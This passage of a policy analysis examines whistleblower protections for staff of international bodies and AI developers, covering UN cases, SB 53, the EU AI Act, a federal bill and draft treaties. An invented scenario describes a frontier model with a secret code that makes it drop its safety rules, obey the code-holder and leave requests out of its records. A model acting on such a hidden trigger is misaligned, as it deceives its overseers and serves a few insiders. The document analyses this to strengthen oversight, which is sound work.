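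Russia, an ally of the accused Syrian government, invited Henderson to an informal meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2020. Speaking by video, he said that science and engineering should resolve the dispute, not political debate. Western governments treated the affair as part of a Russian campaign to discredit the OPCW and protect Syria.

In October 2020 Russia asked the Security Council to hear José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, who supported the inspectors. Russia, China and South Africa voted to let him speak. Six members, including the United States, Britain and France, voted against, and six abstained. The Russian ambassador read out Bustani's statement anyway.

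In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove Bustani from office, and the OPCW's member states voted him out in the middle of his term. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears the OPCW's staff disputes, ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It warned, in effect, that officials could not be independent if governments could dismiss them at will. The tribunal awarded Bustani compensation, but by then he had a successor.

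Both sides had reasons to want a particular answer about Douma, and neither could be trusted to judge the evidence impartially. Russian support gave Henderson an audience but also made his argument easier to dismiss. If the United States and China ran an AI project together and an engineer reported that a model was unsafe, one government might welcome her report because it would slow down the other.

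### What recurs

These are the outcomes for the UN employees, including the pension fund officer whom the Dispute Tribunal found to have been dismissed for whistleblowing:

| Employee | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kompass | Six days to suspend his leave; nine months to clear him | Returned to his post; later resigned |
| Wasserstrom | Seven years from his complaint to the final judgment | $15,000 in costs |
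| Reilly | Nearly nine years from her first request for protection to her last appeal rulings | Damages in a related case; dismissal upheld |
| Pension fund officer | Under 17 months from application to judgment | Reinstatement or 24 months' net base salary, plus $40,000 |

The head of the organization often has the final say. Reilly's case established this for permanent remedies at the UN, and Arias both commissioned the inquiry into the inspectors and judged what it meant. The Secretary-General can also refuse protection more easily than he can give it. Reilly and a colleague said that António Guterres had acknowledged them as whistleblowers when they met at Geneva airport in 2020. Tibulya held that Guterres had no power to grant that status, because protection has to begin with the Ethics Office.

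Wasserstrom's case does not fit so well. The Ethics Office and OIOS, which were both supposed to be independent of management, rejected his claim. OIOS cleared Kompass, but its head had improperly opened the case against him. Taking the decision away from the organization's head therefore does not guarantee a better result, although it removes one obvious conflict of interest.

Long proceedings are common, but obstruction did not cause all of the delay in Reilly's case. One alternate chair retired, she refused to accept another reviewer, and the Dispute Tribunal waited for two related appeals to finish before it took up her later claims. The pension fund officer's case shows that the tribunals can decide a contested dismissal in less than two years.

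Judges award whistleblowers money more often than they reinstate them, although whistleblowers cannot count on money either. The Appeals Tribunal took away Wasserstrom's damages. Reilly won a ruling in May 2019 that the UN had unlawfully failed to act on one of her complaints, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2021 she won part of another claim, with damages that campaigners called "inconsequential" in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General*. Neither ruling saved her job. Francesco Zambon of the World Health Organization said he had suffered retaliation for reporting improper conduct, but the ILO tribunal dismissed his claims in February 2025, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*.

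The pension fund officer has the strongest result, but his judgment came from the same level of court that first ruled for Wasserstrom. According to XUNICEF News and Views, the fund also dismissed four of his colleagues after they raised concerns about its investment strategy and working environment, and they may bring cases too. Kompass is the only employee in the table known to have returned to his old post, and the UN had never dismissed him.

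## Laws, proposals and case studies on insiders in AI development

Most engineers who build frontier AI work for private companies. An engineer whose company fires her for making a report can sue in an ordinary court, because neither secrecy law nor immunity prevents it. In the United States, however, she usually needs a statute that covers the kind of report she made, and legislators have only recently begun to write such statutes for AI.

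### The rules for company staff

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The European Union relies on its AI Act and on a general whistleblower directive from 2019. Congress has not passed its bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
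| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial dangers that the company has not dealt with appropriately |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer, national authorities, or the EU's AI Office | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
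| Protection for going public | No | Yes, if official channels fail to act in time or the danger is imminent | No |

SB 53 sets a high bar for the dangers it covers, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. But SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. That closes much of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues pointed out a few months before the law passed. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. By comparison, UN rules let a staff member report outside the organization after six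 months without a response.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a channel that accepts anonymous reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), two of whom advised the office on the channel, describe it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as the first whistleblowing channel to specialize in AI. Since August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could send the office a report, but the protection comes from the laws of EU countries, which would probably not help her if her American employer dismissed her.

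Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, and the House has its own version. The Senate referred the bill to its health, education, labor and pensions committee, which was still the latest action in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

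The bill would let a worker who suffered retaliation get her job back with double back pay. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that what she reported was true, and her company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a protected report. Gitau and colleagues work for nonprofits that want Congress to pass the bill, but they also list its weaknesses. One is that it protects reports of danger only where the company has failed "to appropriately respond". The company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the report was not protected. The leaders of a secret project could answer an urgent-concern complaint in much the same way.

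The bill would also leave out many of the people who test models for dangerous behavior. AI companies often let independent evaluators examine a model before release, and an evaluator may notice that a company has reported only its good results. The bill would probably not cover her because she works for the evaluation organization, not the company. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. A government project that brought in outside testers would need a similar rule, since the urgent-concern procedure depends on whether the employer belongs to the intelligence community or has a contract with it.

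Pay is another weakness. Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. Employees receive their equity over time, and courts disagree about whether someone who loses her job can recover the part she has not yet received. Engineers who can easily find new jobs may therefore still lose a lot by reporting. Government salaries would remove most of this pressure, but many company staff also depend on their employer for a visa, and the bill does not mention immigration status. Foreign staff of a joint project might have the same problem, because their right to live in the host country would probably end with their job.

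### Speaking in public

Company staff can also address the public directly, without waiting for an official to act. In July 2026, AI company employees did so in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who says in general terms that her industry is moving too fast reveals no secrets. If she publishes internal documents, her company may sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and prosecutors may treat a serious case as theft of trade secrets. She does not face prosecution under the Espionage Act merely for describing a commercial model's test results.

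Classification would rule out most of this route. Even an open letter that hinted at classified test results could lead the FBI to investigate an engineer. People with access to the most sensitive classified information also agree to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, even after they leave. Staff could still sign a letter about AI in general, but they could not tell readers what they had seen.

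A joint project might not classify its work, but it would probably restrict what staff could say in public, as the UN does. The judge in Emma Reilly's case ruled that her letters to governments were protected, but upheld her dismissal for her campaign on Twitter and in interviews.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed, when reporting through them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The last condition would cover the urgent cases that the UN's rules leave out. But the proposal excludes classified information, so it would not help an engineer on a national project. Even a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers does not ask Congress to protect leaks of secrets to the press.

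### A study of 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for lessons in 30 whistleblower cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Ethan Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most cases and filled in 58 fields for each, such as the whistleblower's job, motives and first report. He used interviews and established news outlets, and left a field blank when the evidence was poor. The results are therefore often ranges that cover the possible values of the blank fields.

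Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43 percent of the cases. Intelligence was the most common industry, with six cases, three of them involving the NSA. The sample is therefore closer to a national AI project than the paper's title suggests.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Beri compared the whistleblowers' own accounts, which may be self-serving, with other people's. At least ten held a grudge. The lists contain only people whose reports had some effect, so an investigator who dismissed complaints from resentful employees would have rejected at least a third of these successful cases. Money was a motive in eight cases, though only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them.

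At least 27 of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about the same number understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Roughly four in five of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. In a secret project that gave each team only part of the information, fewer people would understand as much. The number who understood the wrongdoing may also reflect how the cases were chosen, since someone who saw only a fragment is less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

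Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 25 eventually reported to an outsider. Other research on whistleblowers has found the same shift. Thomas Drake, for example, went to his superiors and the inspectors general before he went to a newspaper. At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years.

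Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17 and helped the careers of at least five. Four received death threats, including Mukesh Kapila, a UN official who had spoken out about atrocities in Sudan. At least 13 had feared retaliation beforehand, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Only four whistleblowers sought anonymity, and three of those had leaked US government secrets. The press or WikiLeaks published what Reality Winner and Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent them, but investigators identified both women, and both went to prison. The third, a Justice Department lawyer named Thomas Tamm, was a source for *The New York Times* on warrantless surveillance. The inquiry into that leak brought FBI agents to Drake's home. Tamm's name also came out, though Beri and Baker do not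 count his anonymity as broken because he had told the reporters not to go to jail for him. The fourth, the source of the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, remains unknown. Three cases are too few for a general rule, but they give an engineer no reason to think she could leak classified test results and stay hidden.

The study cannot show which protections work because it has no comparison group of people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and no cases in which a report achieved nothing. Famous whistleblowers are also unlikely to be typical, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. They suspect this bias partly explains why few sought anonymity. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and the paper does not report that a second person coded them independently.

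Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. Some rest more on economic research, or on the experience of other programs, than on the 30 cases. A ban on retaliation is the best supported. Beri and Baker also want the office to accept anonymous reports and pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, possibly more than the 10 to 30 percent that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to only 47 people, so an AI office would need enough staff to sort good reports from bad ones.

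Rewards of this kind would be hard to use in a government project, because the money comes from fines on companies and a government does not normally fine its own secret program. Parliament or Congress would have to set aside money for them.

The recommended advice service would be more useful. A potential whistleblower may not know whether what she has seen is a violation, and stress can impair her judgment. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which produced much of the analysis of the federal bill, already runs a service that lets company staff put questions anonymously to outside experts, as long as they reveal nothing confidential. An engineer on a classified project would need advisers with clearances. John Reidy, the CIA contractor, had no such help when he wrote his appeal.

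### Secure visits to a verifier

Whistleblowers could also help to enforce an international agreement to limit dangerous AI development by exposing governments that cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three use devices in or near AI chips, and the other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Mauricio Baker, the lead author, also supervised Beri's study, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of the idea.

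A state that wanted to cheat could watch its engineers on video or tamper with their computers, so Baker and colleagues do not think encrypted messages would be safe enough. They propose in-person visits instead:

1. The agreement requires the state or company to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the verifier, the body checking compliance, has secured.
2. Every visit lasts the same time, so the employer cannot tell who reported something by who stayed longest.
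3. An employee can read what her employer has declared about her own work. She reads it on a computer that the employer and the verifier guard together, with neither able to see her screen.
4. If the declaration is false, she may describe the violation in general terms and say where to look. She may not hand over models, data or code.

The third step is valuable because an engineer may not know that her project is breaking an agreement. She might know only that a training run took three months, and then learn in the building that her employer had declared one month. The fourth step makes it easier for governments to accept the visits.

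The employer still decides whom to send, so it could leave out the people who know most or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check names against published research and test whether the people sent know what their supposed jobs require. They add that an impostor could reveal the deception. But they call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, because a state could confine the violation to a few loyal people and watch them closely.

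The program also depends on how many people could witness a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would involve hundreds of potential witnesses. There would be fewer if AI systems did most of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but admit that the people in charge could remove this behavior. Removing it would at least require some human accomplices, who might report it.

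Equal visits hide who made a report, but the inspection that follows can still reveal what she said. If inspectors go straight to a hidden server room that only six people knew about, the employer can narrow its suspects to those six. The verifier could delay the inspection or find a second source for the information, though either would take time. Baker and colleagues' working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They do not claim to have tested any of these measures, and the paper has not gone through formal peer review.

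A national project could adopt the visits without a treaty. If every engineer had to meet with an inspector general for half an hour each month, managers could not infer from a meeting that an engineer had complained. The inspector general would still need the power to act on what engineers said.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has written a treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI, which it considers likely to cause human extinction. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the size of AI training runs and bans some research. A new organization, the Coalition Technical Body, would carry out inspections and receive reports. An Executive Council, at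 first made up of the United States and China, would govern the organization. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Article X of the draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who, in good faith and with credible information, report a violation of the agreement or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It would also protect relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. Whistleblowers could report to the coalition or to any member government. Member states would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and the cancellation of visas. Any nondisclosure agreement that would prevent such a report would be void.

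Article X goes much further than the existing rules. If Congress wrote it into US law, an engineer could tell Chinese officials about an illegal American training run without breaking the Espionage Act. Governments might object to this. Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards, noting that people might see such rewards as payment for defecting.

The draft does not guarantee that a whistleblower's report stays secret. It requires the technical body to run confidential channels, anonymous if the whistleblower wishes, and lets it reveal her identity only when strictly necessary. But another paragraph requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering or withholding anything. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data center in China, her report would go to the Chinese government. Negotiators could exempt her name, but the draft does not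 expressly do so, and the details of the report might identify her anyway.

China could also block the inspection. Inspectors may visit a suspected site only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so any member can veto an inspection of itself. The same council decides whether a state has broken the treaty by mistreating a whistleblower. A rival government could still respond alone, since the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes based on "credible evidence". It might therefore act on a mistaken report before anyone neutral had checked it.

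Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help with secure transit. A 1949 law similarly allowed the United States to admit up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families. But asylum is of little use to someone who cannot leave the country. Police in Kosovo took James Wasserstrom's passport over a suspected conflict of interest, and a state hiding a forbidden AI project would have a far stronger reason to stop an engineer at the border.

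### Who hears a complaint about the international body?

These proposals deal with insiders who report a state or company to an international organization. They contain much less about an inspector who discovers that the organization itself is hiding something. For example, an inspector might discover that the technical body's director approved a dangerous training run under pressure from a powerful member and falsified the record. The dispute over the OPCW's report on Douma shows that an inspector could plausibly make this kind of accusation, even though later evidence favored the organization on the main question.

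Article X might partly protect the inspector, since its list of whistleblowers does not exclude the technical body's own staff and it covers falsifying declarations. She could report to a member government, and her nondisclosure agreement would arguably be void. But the penalties in the draft apply to states, not to the technical body or its officials. If she used the coalition's channel, her report would go to the organization she was accusing. The Executive Council could recall the director, but it includes the governments that might have applied the pressure. The articles on retaliation and disputes give her no independent investigator or staff tribunal.

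Baker and colleagues consider misconduct by a verifier, mainly the risk that it steals secrets from the companies it inspects. Their safeguard is to fix in advance what the verifier may ask, so that a company's employees can tell their employer if it asks for more. This protects the inspected company but does not help an employee of the verifier who knows that her superiors have ignored a violation, though the design of institutions was not the paper's main subject.

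Beri and Baker likewise see an international whistleblower program as a way to catch countries that break an agreement. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global AI project only as one of several rival plans, and argue for a halt instead. No known proposal for a joint project says who would investigate a complaint against the project itself. The UN's system has faults, but it includes an investigation office and two tribunals for such cases. The founders of a joint project would have to create equivalents or arrange to use another organization's, as the OPCW does by sending its staff disputes to the ILO tribunal.

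## The same report traced through a national and a joint AI project

In this invented example, a researcher on a secret frontier AI project finds the log of a test that the project director never reported. In the test, the model followed its safety rules until someone typed a certain code, then did whatever that person asked and left the request out of its records. Only four people know the code. The director has told the project's overseers that the model passed every test, and government offices will start using it in 30 days.

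In one version, the project director set this up for himself and three colleagues. In the other, he acted on orders from the head of government or, in the joint project, from the leading member state. In both versions, the national project sits inside the NSA, and the joint project has copied the UN Secretariat's staff rules and answers to a governing board of member states. The results in the table are inferences from the rules and the known cases.

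| Test | National project, project director accused | National project, President accused | Joint project, project director accused | Joint project, leading state accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report reach someone independent? | Probably: an inspector general, then Congress | Only if officials who serve the President let it through | The investigators, if he does not control them; the board only by an outside report | Other governments, if she dares to tell them |
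| Can that person act? | Yes: the President can dismiss him and Congress can investigate | Congress can, if a majority in either chamber is willing | The board can dismiss him; the investigators can only recommend | Only if other members control something the project needs |
| Does she keep job, clearance and liberty? | Liberty, if she stays in official channels; the clearance is doubtful | All three are less certain | She can defend her job in a tribunal | It depends largely on her nationality |
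| Does the misconduct stop before the release? | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly, if the board hears in time | Unlikely |

### Inside a national project

As an NSA employee, the researcher has standing to use the urgent-concern procedure. The U.S. Code lets her take the complaint to either the Pentagon's inspector general or the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. If she chooses the Pentagon's, the Secretary of Defense would later tell her how to contact Congress securely. If she chooses the intelligence community's, the Director of National Intelligence would. Working with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, would not give her standing. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes it as a task force, not a research laboratory.

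She should base the complaint on the project director's false statement to the intelligence committees about the test, because he could dismiss a complaint about the model's safety as a policy disagreement. She would still have to show that the project is an intelligence activity, which is easier at the NSA than elsewhere.

The inspector general has 14 days to judge her credibility. He cannot subpoena an intelligence agency, and the project director's staff run the servers that hold the log. Even if her complaint fails at this stage, the statute reproduced by PolicyRisk gives the community-wide inspector general other reasons to tell Congress:

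- He must notify the committees if he investigates an official whom the President or the Director of National Intelligence appointed.
- He must notify them if he has exhausted every alternative and still cannot get important documents.
- He must report any "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the Director, who has seven days to pass the report on.

The researcher needs no security instructions for any of this, but she cannot make the inspector general open an inquiry. Under the U.S. Code, if he and another inspector general both claim the case and cannot agree, the Director and the head of the department decide who gets it.

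If she has to contact the committees herself, she needs the Director's instructions. Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The force reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In a television interview the month before, Clayton rejected calls for a pause in AI development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He does not run an AI laboratory, and there is no evidence that he would hold up a complaint. But he would decide when the researcher could give Congress a reason to delay a release, while also being responsible for keeping the country's lead in AI.

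Once Congress knows, the committees can question the project director under oath, subpoena the log and threaten the project's budget. They cannot order the NSA to withdraw the model without passing a law, but the President can, and he has good reason to if the project director deceived him too. The national system therefore works best against a project director who acted alone.

#### When the President is the accused

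The President might not deny the arrangement, but say that a military system should obey the commander in chief and that the researcher objects to a lawful policy. This defense is weak because he hid the code from Congress, but a reluctant inspector general could use it to call her complaint a difference of opinion.

In 2019 Justice Department lawyers argued that the urgent-concern procedure did not cover the President's conduct. That argument would be harder to make now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, inspectors general have since gained sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. Congress has also dropped the requirement that the activity fall within the Director's responsibility.

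The officials who would handle the complaint still depend on the President. If the inspector general sees signs of a federal crime, he must tell the Attorney General, whom the President appoints. The Director, another presidential appointee, could refuse to forward the complaint, as the acting Director did in 2019. The President can also remove the inspector general on 30 days' notice. Trump put Michael Atkinson on leave during those 30 days, but since 2022 a President can do this only if he finds that the inspector general's presence poses a threat. The law counts harm to legitimate government interests as such a threat, and a President could interpret that broadly.

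Congress is the only recipient with power over the President. According to Bertrand, the inspector general wrote that such sensitive material would ordinarily go to the Gang of Eight orally, so the evidence might reach only them. Half of the eight belong to the other party, so the President's opponents would at least know. They could speak publicly in Congress without fear of prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate's rules also let its Intelligence Committee vote to disclose classified information, with the full Senate deciding if the President objects.

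#### What a leak to the press would cost

The researcher could go to a newspaper instead, but she would risk prison under the Espionage Act, as Reality Winner did, and the retaliation rules would not protect her job or clearance.

A leak might still stop the release sooner than any official channel, because an arrangement like this works only while it stays secret. But she could not safely publish the code, since anyone who had it might be able to control the model. If she left it out, the government could deny the story, and reporters could not test a classified model.

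### Inside a joint project

UN-style rules would oblige the researcher to report what she found. UN Today acknowledges that this duty does little to ease staff members' fear of retaliation. She would go to the project's internal investigators rather than its ethics office, which is modeled on the UN Ethics Office and so does not receive allegations of misconduct.

The investigators can question people and recommend discipline, but the head of the organization, whom she accuses, would make the decision. The bulletin requires the administration, which he runs, to protect her identity "to the maximum extent possible" (United Nations, 2017).

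If he removes her, she can ask the staff tribunal to suspend the decision. A judge did that for Anders Kompass in six days. But the tribunal could not order the project to publish the test or delay the model, so she might keep her job while the release went ahead.

The governing board could stop the release and dismiss the project director. But the UN's list of internal recipients includes no body of member states, so a letter to the board would count as an outside report. To keep her protection, she would have to show that she could not use the internal channels. She could argue that the director had hidden a test and would probably delete the log. He could reply that the investigators would have secured the log if she had gone to them.

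The same conditions would apply if she told her own government. Her government could raise the matter with the board that day, and would have reason to, because a hidden code in a shared model threatens every member that does not have the code.

#### When the leading member state is the accused

If the leading state ordered the arrangement, the project director would be only its agent, and dismissing him would not remove the state's influence. The board's power to act would depend on its voting rules. NATO's council decides by consensus, so one ally can block a decision. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, decides most questions by majority. If a joint project required consensus, as NATO does, the accused state could veto an inquiry into itself.

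The ethics office would be of little use against a government. The UN's definition of retaliation covers harm to a person's job or working conditions, including threatened or recommended harm (United Nations, 2017, French text). It would not cover the leading state prosecuting the researcher or putting pressure on her parents at home.

Her options would therefore depend heavily on her nationality. A citizen of another member state could go home and tell her government, but a citizen of the leading state would have to report her own government to a foreign one, which her country's prosecutors might call espionage.

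Even these rules depend on the founders having prepared well. According to Third World Network, the UN Joint Inspection Unit's 2018 review of 23 protection policies found that most began as "ad hoc responses" to high-profile cases or to requests from member states. A new AI project might likewise have no tested policy until after its first scandal.

### Whose secrecy laws bind the staff

In practice, staff of a joint body remain subject to their own countries' secrecy laws. NATO members agreed in 1997 to protect information that belongs to the alliance or that another member has given it. Each government must also vet its own nationals before they see NATO information classified Confidential or higher, so a NATO employee's access to that information depends on her home government as well as her employer.

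National courts can enforce these obligations. In 1994, a German court sentenced Rainer Rupp, a German economist who had passed alliance documents to East Germany for years while on NATO's staff in Brussels, to 12 years in prison. The case shows that employees of an international organization can be imprisoned in their home country for giving away its secrets. Because Rupp was a spy, it doesn't show how the court would have treated a whistleblower.

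In the United States, information that an international organization supplies in confidence can be classified as foreign government information, and the executive order on classification presumes that disclosing it without authorization would harm national security. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers information that the government has entrusted to international organizations, and the act has no public-interest defense.

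The IAEA depends less on national enforcement. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. If they do, the agency itself can only discipline them. But US law would still restrict what an American inspector could disclose from earlier work on nuclear weapons.

Seconded staff have a further worry because they expect to return to a government job. Soldiers sent to a NATO headquarters also stay under their own country's military law. In the example, a seconded researcher who reported the leading state could lose her clearance at home, and the project's tribunal probably could not order a government to restore it.

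A joint frontier AI project would probably resemble NATO more than the IAEA, since the members would want to protect the model from theft and might use it for defense. The founders could reduce the risk to whistleblowers by classifying test results so that every member state's representatives may see them. Reporting the results to another member government might then be lawful, although the researcher would want a lawyer's opinion first.

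### The case for a national project

**An elected legislature can compel answers and cut off funding.** In 2019 a chairman's subpoena helped bring the Ukraine complaint to the committees. No international board has comparable power over the government that leads it.

Legislators may not want to use these powers against a President of their own party. In 2025 the committees' majorities did not force the release of the instructions that the complainant against Tulsi Gabbard needed. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark by a writer who helped draft the 2004 law that reorganized US intelligence, accuses Congress of abandoning its oversight more generally. It does not discuss whistleblowers, but it criticizes Congress for letting Bill Pulte, who had no national security background, become acting Director in 2026 without a hearing. The House Intelligence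 Committee did approve a bill in July 2026 that prioritizes oversight reforms, according to Vance (2026), *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Still, the researcher would have to hope that the other party held at least one chamber.

Independent courts can restrain the government. They made it harder to convict Thomas Drake, whose prosecutors withdrew evidence rather than reveal it to a jury.

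But Drake was a defendant, and courts offer less to a researcher trying to warn Congress within a month. If she has lost her clearance, she usually cannot bring her claim to a judge at all, and the urgent-concern statute bars judicial review of how the Director handled her complaint. Courts can enforce a committee's subpoena, but slowly. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

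The US government would have trouble blocking a news story about the code, because in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers.

But the government can prosecute the source. A small project would have few suspects, and a researcher who knows that may never call a reporter. Newspapers can still help without receiving secrets. Once *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint against Gabbard existed, further delay would have been harder to explain.

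### The case for a joint project

If the President is accused, everyone in the national project's reporting chain except Congress works for him. In a joint project, no single government controls every recipient, so the researcher could report to another government's officials.

A member government that receives the researcher's report may still be unable to help her. If the leading state owns the data centers, supplies most of the engineers and keeps the only full copy of the model, the other members could learn everything about the code and still have no means of stopping its use. They might also put their relationship with the leading state ahead of her report. In 2002, for example, the United States persuaded enough governments to remove the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Another member might use the report to bargain for its own access to the code, which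 would leave her exposed and the model unchanged.

This premise holds only if the members share control of the machines as well as the board. For example, two members could each host part of the computing power, or a release could require keys that different governments hold.

A UN-style project could dismiss the researcher but not prosecute or imprison her, so she could take more risks than an NSA employee. She could also challenge the dismissal before judges.

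Rupp's prison sentence weakens this premise by showing that member governments can prosecute. The premise holds only for information the project produced itself, and only if the treaty does not require members to punish leaks. Immunity may also protect the project director from prosecution for hiding the test.

Which setting is better for the researcher depends on who is responsible for the wrongdoing. If a project director acted alone, a national system is better because his superiors can dismiss him at once and Congress can call him to testify. A joint project is better if the wrongdoer is a head of government, provided that other members share control of the model and the researcher is not one of his own citizens.

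### How fast a report would have to move

The release is 30 days away. Applied to the example, the documented cases and formal limits give these results:

| Route | Time taken or allowed | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| US urgent concern, if everyone meets the legal deadlines | 21 days | 9 days before |
| Kompass: from telling the French to investigators at work in Bangui | 9 days | 21 days before |
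| 2019 complaint to the intelligence committees | 44 days | 14 days after |
| 2025 complaint about Gabbard to the Gang of Eight | 257 days | More than 7 months after |
| UN rules: wait for an internal answer before reporting outside | 6 months | About 5 months after |

These times cover only the period until someone able to act received the report or began work. Stopping the misconduct could take longer. Occasionally it could take less time, because officials who know that a complaint exists sometimes change course before anyone forces them to. In 2019 the White House released the aid to Ukraine 30 days after the complaint, two weeks before the committees received the complaint.

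Kompass's route was the fastest because he had a government contact and did not ask for permission. A researcher without his rank would need longer to find the right person. She might also end up telling a government that has no power over the project, whereas the people Kompass told had power over the accused soldiers.

AI development could move faster than a complaint even without a fixed release date. Scher and colleagues, who campaign for a halt, describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce vastly more capable successors in "months or a few years". Others expect slower progress. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A President who believed this would expect a 257-day delay to erase the whole lead, and would be tempted to deploy the model before the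 inquiry ended.

In mid-2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months, according to The Bulwark. If the model in the example had that ability, the four people with the code could do serious damage while an inspector general was still trying to obtain the log. A release would also be hard to undo once many offices depended on the model.

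### Clauses that would change the result

Under the Senate committee's 2026 bill, inspectors general would have seven days to give the employee security guidance. If the inspector general in the example rejected the complaint on day 14 and the researcher immediately said that she would contact Congress, she would have guidance by day 21, nine days before the release. Congress could make the clause safer by allowing her to deliver the complaint to the committees' own security staff if no guidance arrives. AP reported that in February 2026 the lawyers for Gabbard's office told the complainant's lawyer that there might be other ways to appear before Congress, but that the briefing he had offered was not one of them. That rule would tell the complainant exactly which way is allowed. It would not help if the President had already replaced the inspector general or if Congress could not get the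 log.

**Each project should have a recipient whom the accused cannot block.** In the United States, the inspector general could send every such complaint to the senior member of each party on both committees on the same day, and any one of them could demand the underlying evidence. This would raise the risk of leaks, but only from a few people who already handle secrets. In a joint project, the staff rules should name a committee of the board as an internal recipient, so that the researcher would not have to prove that other channels had failed. A member state accused in a report would have to leave the committee while the other members considered the case.

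The treaty banning chemical weapons offers a useful model for the committee's next step. When one state demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither of the two states may vote. An accused government therefore can't stop an inspection by withholding its consent. The weakness is that states have been reluctant to request these inspections, and none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century.

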